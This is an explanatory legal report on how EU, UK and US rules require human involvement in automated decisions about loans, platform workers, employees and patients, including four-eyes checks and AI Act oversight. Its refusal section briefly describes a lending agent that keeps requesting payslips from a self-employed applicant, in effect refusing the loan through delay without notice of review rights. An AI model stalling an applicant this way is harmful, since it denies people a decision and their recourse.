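The EU may make the contract exception easier to use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a rule on when companies may make them. The Commission also wanted to stop the argument that automation is unnecessary whenever a human could make the decision. *Beyond Simplification* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the package goes well beyond simplification and weakens core GDPR safeguards.

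The Council of the EU, where member states negotiate their position, left the structure of Article 22 unchanged in its first draft in February 2026. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April, the Council's presidency had reintroduced an amendment in a milder form. According to the explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the text keeps the prohibition and its three exceptions but relaxes the necessity test in recital 38. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding.

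Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the fact that a human could also take a decision would not prevent a company from automating it fully. Where several equally effective *automated* solutions exist, the company should choose the less intrusive one. WP251 requires a bank to consider whether a credit officer would be a less intrusive alternative, but under the draft the bank would only have to compare automated systems.

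Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's final mandate on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The June text was a draft and negotiations continued after the summer, so a bank should check recital 38 in the agreed version (document 14756/26) before basing plans on it.

The European Parliament still has to adopt its position before the two sides can negotiate. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for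 Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Until a final text takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Scoring, refusing and terminating

Whether computing a credit score (point 2) counts as a decision depends on how the bank uses the score. If officers treat it as one factor among several and often depart from it, Article 22 probably applies only to the steps after scoring. If the bank's agent rejects everyone below a cut-off of 600, the score determines the outcome, and after SCHUFA the scoring step is probably the decision. An officer who receives only the files that pass the cut-off has no part in those refusals, so the bank must either send the officer the rejected files as well or rely on an exception and offer review. The AI Act separately requires human oversight of credit scoring.

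For a refusal (point 3), an EU bank can either have an officer examine each case with the power to decide differently, or let the agent refuse under the contract exception, explain the result and provide a human review to anyone who asks. The second option carries legal risk while the meaning of "necessary" is contested, though a relaxed recital 38 would reduce that risk. A UK bank can already use the second option for ordinary data. The Court of Justice interprets "decision" broadly, so an agent that keeps asking a self-employed applicant for payslips has arguably refused the loan too, but nobody has told the applicant of any right to a review.

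Termination (point 7) clearly has a legal effect, because it ends the contract. The contract exception is harder to use here than for a refusal, because terminations are rare and the bank cannot easily claim that human involvement is impractical. The bank could still argue that enforcing the agreed terms is part of performing the contract. Under the current EU rule, it is safer for an officer to decide each termination after reading the file and hearing from the borrower.

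If the agent may terminate the loan alone, as UK law permits with safeguards, the timing of the review matters. Neither Article 22 nor its UK replacement expressly suspends a decision while a person reconsiders it. A borrower who wins the review three weeks later may already have sold the van to repay the loan. The bank can avoid this by giving notice of the planned termination and waiting for the review before demanding repayment.

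## Which newer laws keep decisions about workers, patients and borrowers with people?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers any solely automated decision with serious enough effects, so companies and courts have to argue about which decisions qualify and how much a person must do. Several newer laws settle part of that argument by naming specific decisions, such as closing a driver's account or refusing a treatment. They also specify what the person must do, and these requirements differ enough that a company whose reviewer reads nothing could comply more easily with some laws than with others.

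### Closing a platform worker's account

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, whether or not they count as employees. Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, and any other decision "of equivalent detriment". These are reserved decisions in the strict sense. The article has no exception for urgent cases, so if software suspects fraud at three in the morning, the account stays open unless an employee acts.

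The directive does not define what taking a decision involves. Article 10(2) requires staff who oversee and evaluate the automated systems to have competence, training, authority to override the software and protection from dismissal, but these requirements do not extend to other staff who close accounts. A platform could therefore argue that an employee who clicks to confirm a recommendation has taken the decision. Courts would probably be sceptical, given how the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's reviewers in Kraków.

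Article 11 makes it riskier for a platform to have a person make decisions in name only. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. An employee who never opened the file will struggle to give reasons, although a language model could write plausible ones. Fines can reach the GDPR's maximum.

A platform can also deprive someone of income without taking action against their account. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Whether a lower ranking counts as "equivalent detriment" matters because software changes rankings constantly, and no staff could decide each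 change.

The same article reports a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported and leave out mistakes that nobody corrected, but they suggest that a person reviewing proposed deactivations would find many that should be stopped.

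The EU's Platform Work Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, only three of the 27 (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) had done so by the day before the deadline, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Most platform workers in the EU therefore still depend on older law, mainly the GDPR. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million under the GDPR for firing drivers through automated systems.

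### Firing and disciplining employees in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, applies to ordinary employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). In the press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as the first such law in the United States.

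The act bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire anyone. These systems are typically predictive AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate it first. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the reviewer can use the data that produced the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product and witness interviews. The employer must disregard any output that the reviewer cannot confirm or considers wrong, partial or misleading. An employer that goes ahead with the discipline or firing must tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on a system and that a person corroborated the result.

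Letting the reviewer choose the evidence weakens the duty. The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis summarises an earlier version that required an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used a system's output to assist in such a decision. Under the final act, a reviewer can check the output against the system's own data. Suppose a warehouse system recommends a warning because a worker's scanner sat idle for 40 minutes. The reviewer finds the 40 idle minutes in the log and confirms the output. The log is correct, but the worker spent that time helping an injured colleague, which the reviewer would have learned only by asking someone.

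Letting supervisors override an automated system may change little, as Amazon's Baltimore warehouse shows. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told the US labor relations regulator that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". When The Verge published the letter, Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. The warehouse had dismissed roughly 300 of about 2,500 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, according to SmarterArticles. SB 947 would require more than Amazon described, because someone would have to check each dismissal that rested mainly on the system. But a supervisor could arguably meet that requirement by comparing the recommendation with the idle-time log.

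The penalty is $500 per violation, and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. A version from earlier in 2026, as summarized on Mondaq, would also have let workers and their unions sue and seek punitive damages. If corroborating a dismissal properly takes $100 of a manager's time, an employer who cared only about the fine would skip it unless the chance of being fined exceeded one in five. Employers have other reasons to be careful, since a fired worker may have a discrimination or contract claim and can use the notice as a starting point.

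### Denying treatment to patients

Health insurers commonly pay only for medically necessary care. California has long allowed only a physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A case at the insurer Cigna showed why requiring a qualified reviewer may not be enough.

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx. The software checked the test or procedure on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, it sent the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Doctors could sign these refusals in batches without opening a patient's file, and a former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 took about ten seconds. One refused claim was for a $350 vitamin D blood test that a doctor had ordered for Nick van Terheyden,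 himself a physician.

According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours. Cigna had estimated that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so a right to review would have left most mistakes in place.

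Cigna disputed the reporting and described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI, that sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't prevent anyone from getting care, although a patient could still be left with the bill. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023, and in 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

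California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, responds to this kind of practice. It bars AI, algorithms and any "other software tool", including simple sorting software, from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or competent health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also applies to reviews after treatment. The state regulator can impose administrative penalties, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. However, state insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover a large share of American workers.

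SB 1120 gives the reviewer a more specific task than the Platform Work Directive does. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds breaks the law because he or she has not considered anyone's medical history. But the statute sets no minimum review time, and a patient cannot tell from a signed letter how long the doctor spent on the case. The 1.2-second figure became public only because reporters obtained internal records.

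The ban on *delay* stops an insurer's software from holding up a request indefinitely instead of formally refusing it. It would also be useful in lending, where the bank's agent does much the same when it keeps asking a self-employed applicant for payslips. The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer can arguably let software approve requests and send only the doubtful ones to a doctor.

### Colorado's presumption that a visible score mattered

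Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and essential government services, but does not reserve any of them to a person. It expressly protects job applicants. A company that uses a covered system must give notice and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the system's role. The person can then request "meaningful human review", according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

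These duties apply only if the system's output "materially influences" the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. An employer would probably argue that the duties don't apply because the software only ranks applicants and a recruiter decides.

The state's Attorney General answered that argument in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker:

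- made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and subject expertise for an independent review.

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps rebut the presumption. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate.

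Suppose a recruiter receives 300 ranked applications and spends five minutes reading each of the top 20. The employer may be able to show that those 20 received a real review. It can't show this for the other 280 applicants, whom the ranking eliminated, so it must give each of them an explanation and the chance to request human review. It must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45 days, without help from AI.

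Business groups objected to an earlier version of the presumption. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the August draft applied it when the output was consistent with the final outcome. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this condition "penalizes accuracy", because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. Arithmetic supports the objection. If a tool and a recruiter each make the right yes-or-no decision 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree in 90.5 per cent of cases without either influencing the other.

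In Staney's account, the adopted rule has no consistency condition, so seeing the score is enough to trigger the presumption. Disagreement with the score now counts as evidence for the employer, which could tempt a company to overrule the software occasionally just to create that evidence. Hiding the score until the recruiter has recorded a decision would be a better way to avoid the presumption, although it would lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

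California's new privacy regulations, which also apply from 1 January 2027, are less strict on companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's list is similar, but under its law the starting assumption is that the software played a part in the decision.

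Colorado's law carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. According to Staney, the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. A court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

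### Refusing credit

PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules define financial services to include both activities, so a bank there has to consider automated terminations (point 7) as well as refusals (point 3).

A lenders' group, the American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), asked Colorado to accept documented cut-offs for credit scores, bankruptcies and missed payments as evidence against the presumption. It argued that software applying such a rule only does what staff did by hand, more efficiently. According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepted hard cut-offs as such evidence if they were applied consistently. If the final rules keep that provision, a bank that rejects everyone with a score below 600 could fall outside Colorado's law. In the EU, the same practice probably counts as an automated decision after SCHUFA.

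The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives borrowers a more specific right to human intervention. Under Article 18, consumers can request it whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The lender must then clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. It must also let the consumer respond and, on request, review both the assessment and the lending decision. If it refuses a loan after such an assessment, it must tell the consumer about this right.

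The directive uses the word "involves", so an applicant has the right to a review however many people took part in the original decision. Having a clerk confirm each refusal does not remove that right.

The directive covers fewer borrowers than the GDPR. It protects only people who borrow for private purposes, so the baker who takes out a business loan in her own name cannot use it, though Article 22 may protect her. It also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. The right covers only the assessment and the decision to lend, so it does not help someone whose existing loan the agent terminates.

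### Which duties could a nominal reviewer satisfy?

| Law and start date | What triggers it | What the person must do | Penalty | Would a nominal reviewer be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive; national laws due 2 December 2026 | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account or contract | Take the decision | Up to the GDPR maximum | Perhaps on paper, but the platform must give written reasons |
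| SB 947, California; 1 July 2027 | Relying primarily on a system to fire or discipline | Corroborate the output | $500 per violation | Often, by matching the output to the system's own data |
| SB 1120, California; 1 January 2025 | Refusing, delaying or changing care for lack of medical necessity | Decide, as a qualified professional, on the patient's own records | Administrative penalties; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime | No, but outsiders can rarely detect one |
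| SB 26-189, Colorado; 1 January 2027, enforcement suspended | An output that materially influences a decision on a job, loan or other listed matter | Review the decision on request; an independent review beforehand can take the system outside the law | Up to $20,000 per violation | No, because the company must produce evidence of the review |
| Consumer Credit Directive, EU; 20 November 2026 | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Explain and reconsider on request | Set by each member state | Not before the decision; a careless review afterwards might pass |

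Colorado's law is the hardest to satisfy by having a person merely sign off. A company whose reviewers averaged 1.2 seconds per case could not show that they had the time they needed, whereas under SB 1120 someone else would first have to discover that figure. But a Colorado company that fails the test can still let software decide if it gives the notices and offers reviews. SB 1120 forbids software from refusing care, so it protects patients more strongly on paper but relies more on inspectors to enforce it.

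Employers object mainly to the burden of compliance. Danielle Ochs of Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, told the Guardian that "having 10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" does not reflect reality, as SmarterArticles reports. Newsom had vetoed a predecessor of SB 947 in 2025 because it would have imposed notices on businesses using even "the most innocuous tools". The final act dropped the advance notice requirement. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads the union federation that sponsored the bill, defended the principle "that bosses should have souls". Her argument is about how a worker deserves to be treated, so it would hold even if the software made fewer mistakes than a manager.

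The cost objection looks weak for dismissals. If Amazon had spent two hours reviewing each of the 300 dismissals in Baltimore, the reviews would have taken 600 hours over about 13 months, less than a third of one full-time job. Warnings are probably far more common, and hiring involves larger numbers still. Colorado limits its right to human review to what is commercially reasonable, and Ogletree asks whether reconsidering every one of hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants would meet that test. If a company rejected 5,000 applicants and 2 per cent of them asked for a review, it would have 100 reviews to do, or 50 hours of work at half an hour each. Colorado's adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, says that it and two consumer and children's groups had urged the state to strengthen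 its rules.

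## How do banks' four-eyes rules work, and when do they fail?

The laws on dismissals, medical treatment and consumer loans mostly rely on a single reviewer. Banks often use a four-eyes rule, which requires two people to each take part in a decision or check it. (The EU AI Act has a similar requirement for biometric matches.) The rule works differently for the people who run a bank, the staff who approve its loans and those who send its payments.

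### Two people at the top

The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive (*Directive 2013/36/EU*, 2013) allows supervisors to license a bank only if "at least two persons effectively direct the business". EU law has contained a version of this rule since 1977. The rule does not require the two to decide anything jointly, or either of them to see a loan before the bank makes it.

Four regional banks in the French cooperative group Crédit Agricole wanted the chairmen of their boards to count among the people who "effectively direct" a bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) accepted the four men as chairmen but not as effective directors. The banks replied that this undermined the four-eyes rule. They argued that a chairman provides a more independent second pair of eyes than a deputy chief executive, because only the deputy answers to the chief executive.

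The EU's General Court (2018) ruled that the two people who direct a bank must be board members who also hold executive power, so a seat on the board is not enough by itself. The court observed that the directive never states the purpose of the two-person rule, which could be to keep the bank running if one director is unable to work, to have the two monitor each other, or both. The directive does state that board members from outside management are there to challenge and oversee the executives, and a chairman who helped to run the bank would be overseeing his own work.

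The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) later changed the terms. In the amended text, which Lawplayer reproduces, "senior management" means natural persons below board level, and those who effectively direct the bank belong to the board "in its management function". The test still seems to be whether a person holds executive power. According to Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024), supervisors can also no longer let one person serve as both chairman and chief executive. Member states had to apply the first of these changes from January 2026.

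The Crédit Agricole banks lost, but they were right that a deputy who depends on the chief executive for promotion may be slow to object. The same problem affects a junior employee who checks a manager's payment.

### Two votes on a loan

Germany's lending rules try to keep the second person independent of the first. The financial supervisor, BaFin, sets them out in *MaRisk* (2026), a circular on risk management that it reissued on 30 June 2026. The circular distinguishes the sales side (*Markt*), which brings in a loan and votes on it, from the back office (*Marktfolge*), which casts another vote. Riskier loans need a yes from both. The two sides must have separate reporting lines up to and including the management board, and if a committee decides, the sales side cannot outvote the back office.

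If the two votes differ, the bank must either refuse the loan or pass it to a higher level. A refusal therefore does not need a second person's agreement. The two votes protect the bank against bad loans but do little for applicants it wrongly rejects.

The second voter must at least do a plausibility check, but does not have to repeat the first voter's work. In this check, the back office considers whether the case for the loan is clear and whether its amount and form are defensible. The employee must have access to all the essential loan documents, but could arguably meet this standard by reading a well-written summary and opening the documents only if something looked odd.

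There are also several exceptions:

- A bank may settle for one vote on loans that it classes as low-risk. BaFin expects standardised retail lending usually to qualify.
- A bank with a balance sheet of up to €1 billion may do without the two votes if its top managers handle the riskier loans themselves.
- A loan to rescue a struggling borrower needs only the back office's vote.
- For loans to the bank's own staff, where there is usually no sales side, another suitable department, such as human resources, takes part.

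The circular no longer covers banks that the ECB supervises directly, which are generally the largest. Regulation Tomorrow, in *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026), expects that some of them may keep applying parts of it voluntarily. The new text is about a third shorter, but BaFin denies in its cover letter, *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), that this lowers the general standard. The letter gives banks until 1 January 2027 to meet any additional requirements.

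### How much a second checker adds

Banks commonly have one employee, called the maker, enter a payment and another, called the checker, check it before the money moves. Large or unusual payments may also need a third person's approval.

Suppose two people review the same payments and each catches 60 per cent of the bad ones. Either reviewer alone would let 40 per cent through. If their misses are independent, meaning that one person missing a bad payment does not affect the other's chance of missing it, together they let through 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

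Misses are rarely independent, and a correlation, r, measures how far they go together. Call the two catch rates p₁ and p₂, and the miss rates q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂. Give each person a variable that equals 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The average of this variable is q and its variance is pq. The chance that both people miss is the average of the two variables multiplied together, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, √(p₁q₁) and √(p₂q₂). This gives:

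joint miss rate = q₁q₂ + r·√(p₁q₁p₂q₂)

If both people catch 60 per cent, the formula reduces to 0.16 + 0.24r.

| Correlation between misses (r) | Bad payments that pass both people | Share of the first person's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

The last column measures what the bank gets for the second salary. With a correlation of 0.5, the second person still catches 60 per cent of all bad payments but only 30 per cent of those that the first person missed. The bank would do equally well with one person who caught 72 per cent. (If the two catch rates differ, r cannot reach 1, because a pair can never miss more than its better member would miss alone.)

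Two careful people who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses, because they find the same errors difficult. Suppose that half of all bad payments are obvious and each person catches 90 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and each person catches 30 per cent. Each person still catches 60 per cent overall. But 1 per cent of the obvious bad payments and 49 per cent of the subtle ones get past both people. That is 25 per cent of all bad payments, which gives a correlation of 0.375 between their misses.

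A second person can also make the first less careful. Suppose each relaxes because the other will look too, and each catches 40 per cent of bad payments instead of 60. Then 36 per cent get past both, even if their misses are independent, which is barely better than the 40 per cent that one attentive person would miss. If each catches only 35 per cent, 42 per cent get through, which is worse than with one attentive person.

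Requiring two approvals also blocks more sound transactions. If each of two loan officers wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good applications, independently of the other, the pair rejects nearly 10 per cent. Germany lets banks pass a disagreement to a higher level, which can get some of these loans approved but takes a third person's time.

### Three approvals for Revlon

Citibank administered a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it was supposed to send them $7.8 million in interest. At the same time, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) traces the payment mistake to how the bank's software, Flexcube, handled this exchange.

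The federal trial court in New York found that staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account so that only the interest left the bank. To divert it, they had to enter that account's number in three fields. The employee who entered the transaction filled in only one, labelled "principal". A second employee checked the entry, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three believed that this field was enough, although the bank's manual listed the other two as well.

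Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning gave them no reason to stop. Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money, and discovered the mistake the next day.

Some recipients returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. In 2021, the trial court allowed them to keep it. An appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, as East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022) reports. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records settlements with all ten that December.

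If each of the three had independently caught 60 per cent of errors, only 6.4 per cent would have passed them all. For this error, though, their approvals were almost completely dependent, because each person checked the screen against the same mistaken rule and found that it matched. A fourth person with the same belief would have approved it too. Looking more closely at the screen would not have helped, because they needed the manual or a display of the total about to leave the bank.

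### An $81 trillion credit

The mistake was much easier to see in the second case, when Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*).

In mid-March 2024, a bank's sanctions-screening system blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official checked the transaction and missed the error, and the bank processed it at the start of the next business day, in April.

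A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the credit appeared. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citigroup told Fortune that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that its preventative controls would have stopped any funds from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

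Gandel and Franklin do not report why the second official missed a figure several hundred times the bank's market value. The official may have relied on the colleague, misread a long row of digits on an unfamiliar screen, or confirmed without looking. The third employee caught the error while looking at account balances, where a wrong entry of this size causes an obvious discrepancy whether or not anyone understands the back-up screen.

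This suggests that a second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. A second person retyping the amount on a different screen would probably have caught the error. If both people had used the same screen, both could have left the zeros in place and entered the same wrong amount.

Two famous failures cannot show how often four-eyes checks fail, because the errors that checkers stop do not make the news. Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to the internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. In each one the bank processed a wrong amount and later recovered the money, so any earlier checks had failed. But banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, and nobody outside the bank can calculate what share of errors its checkers catch without knowing how many they caught.

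### When an agent prepares the file

Suppose the lending agent takes over the sales side's work. It collects the documents, assesses the borrower, recommends a loan of €200,000 and writes a summary for an officer in the back office. BaFin allows automated credit decisions if the bank specifies the products, customer segments and limits they may cover. For loans that need two votes, the circular assigns the first vote to a department and describes the second voter as an employee. It does not expressly address an agent casting either vote. A cautious bank would have a person on the sales side take responsibility for the first vote, although that person too could start approving the agent's recommendations without checking them.

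The officer now depends on the agent for information, whoever formally casts the first vote. Suppose the agent mistakes a one-off bonus for part of the borrower's regular salary and records a monthly income of €6,000 instead of €4,000. It calculates correctly from the wrong figure and writes a clear, consistent summary. A plausibility check is poorly suited to catching this kind of error because nothing in the summary looks implausible. The officer can find the error only by checking the payslips, which the rules make available, but sees no reason in the summary to open them.

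The effect can be large even if the agent performs well. Suppose a bank should refuse 1,000 applications and the agent stops 900 of them. An officer who works from the original documents and catches 60 of the remaining 100 lets 40 bad loans through. An officer who works from the agent's summary and catches only 15 lets 85 through.

When a bank tests an officer by planting errors in files, it should use the kind of errors the agent makes, each with the summary the agent would write for it. An officer may catch most errors planted in a random sample yet miss most of those that get past the agent, because these are subtle and come with a convincing explanation.

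Replacing the officer with a second agent would not necessarily help. If both agents use the same language model, they may well misread the same payslip in the same way, even if one is labelled the reviewer. A different model working from the original documents would be a better choice, but both models can still accept the same forgery.

An agent could also be a useful second checker because its mistakes differ from a person's. It can compare every figure in a summary with the underlying documents, which a back-office employee rarely has time to do. For this to work, the agent should not have written the summary.

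### Large loans and payouts

At a smaller German bank, a €200,000 loan (point 4) needs two votes unless the bank classifies it as low-risk. A standardised, well-secured loan could count as low-risk even above the bank's own €100,000 threshold. If the loan does need two votes, the back-office officer should get the income and debt figures from the original documents before reading the agent's recommendation. This takes longer than a plausibility check, so a bank might do it only for the largest loans and a random sample of the others.

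When banks process loans by computer, BaFin also requires technical safeguards that keep the sales side and the back office separate within the software. An agent that drafts the sales side's vote and can also edit the back office's records would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, even if two different people click to approve.

Before a payout (point 6), the bank must check that someone with the proper authority approved the loan and that the borrower has met the contract's conditions. The German rules mention the four-eyes principle as one way to do this but do not require it. A clerk should compare the agent's payment instruction with the signed contract and with account details that the bank has confirmed directly with the borrower, because comparing it with the agent's own summary adds almost nothing.

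Software can match amounts and account numbers more reliably than a clerk, who may also check less carefully after approving hundreds of correct payments. After the $81 trillion error, Citigroup said it would continue to replace manual processes with automated controls. A person is more useful when the details match but the payment makes little sense, such as when a borrower changes the receiving account an hour before a loan is paid out.

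The check also has to come before the money leaves the bank. A review of balances after 90 minutes was soon enough to catch a mistaken entry between two of Citigroup's own accounts, but the Revlon money had reached other companies by the time anyone noticed, and the dispute over it lasted more than two years.

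## What does the EU AI Act require of human overseers?

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies because a company uses AI, whereas banks' four-eyes rules apply regardless of who prepares the loan file. The Act's oversight duties cover only uses it classes as high-risk, and they mostly require supervision. Only the duty for biometric identification requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

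The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on one, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own lending agent is both provider and deployer.

### Which agents are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. Or it can serve one of a closed list of purposes in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, education and policing.

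Many agents fall outside the AI Act's human oversight duties, including those that pay suppliers, negotiate with a wholesaler or move money between a company's accounts, however large the sums. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes most AI systems as posing limited to no risk.

Annex III does list systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this entry in detail, though they are not binding. For a loan to an individual, they suggest the following results if a separate system handled each of the eight decision points:

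| Task | High-risk by itself? |
|---|---|
| Asking for documents (1) | Probably not, because flagging an incomplete form can be a narrow procedural task |
| Computing a score (2) | Yes |
| Refusing or approving (3 and 4) | Yes, if the system assesses whether the applicant can repay |
| Signing and paying out (5 and 6) | No, because Annex III does not list these tasks |
| Terminating (7) | Unclear; monitoring loans solely for internal risk control is outside, but ending a loan goes further |
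| Widening permissions (8) | No |

Splitting the agent into modules does not avoid the rules. Under its draft, the European Commission would assess linked components as one system if they jointly influence a decision about someone's credit, and the draft expressly mentions agentic systems. But if a credit score has several purposes, the draft limits the compliance assessment to the high-risk one. A bank could argue by analogy that the Act does not require oversight of the payout, even when the same agent makes it.

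Real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change a system's classification under the AI Act, which depends on the system's purpose. An agent that only recommends loan refusals to an officer is therefore as high-risk as one that refuses loans on its own. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts from high-risk classification some systems that play a minor role, such as sorting documents, but never one that profiles individuals, which includes scoring borrowers.

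Whether the system is high-risk also depends on the borrower's legal form. If the baker's limited company applies for a loan, assessing the company is not high-risk. Under the draft, that remains true even if the bank also assesses her because she is backing the loan. If she borrows in her own name, the draft would exclude a system from the high-risk category if it uses only business data. An agent that reads her bank statements will probably also process data on her personal finances, which would make it high-risk.

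The draft could also cover agents that nobody designed for lending. If a provider markets an agent for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion. If the provider excludes credit scoring but the bank adapts the agent for it, the bank takes on the provider's duties.

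### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 mainly regulates design. Its first paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes a suitable interface, since one that shows a loan officer only "loan refused" would allow little oversight.

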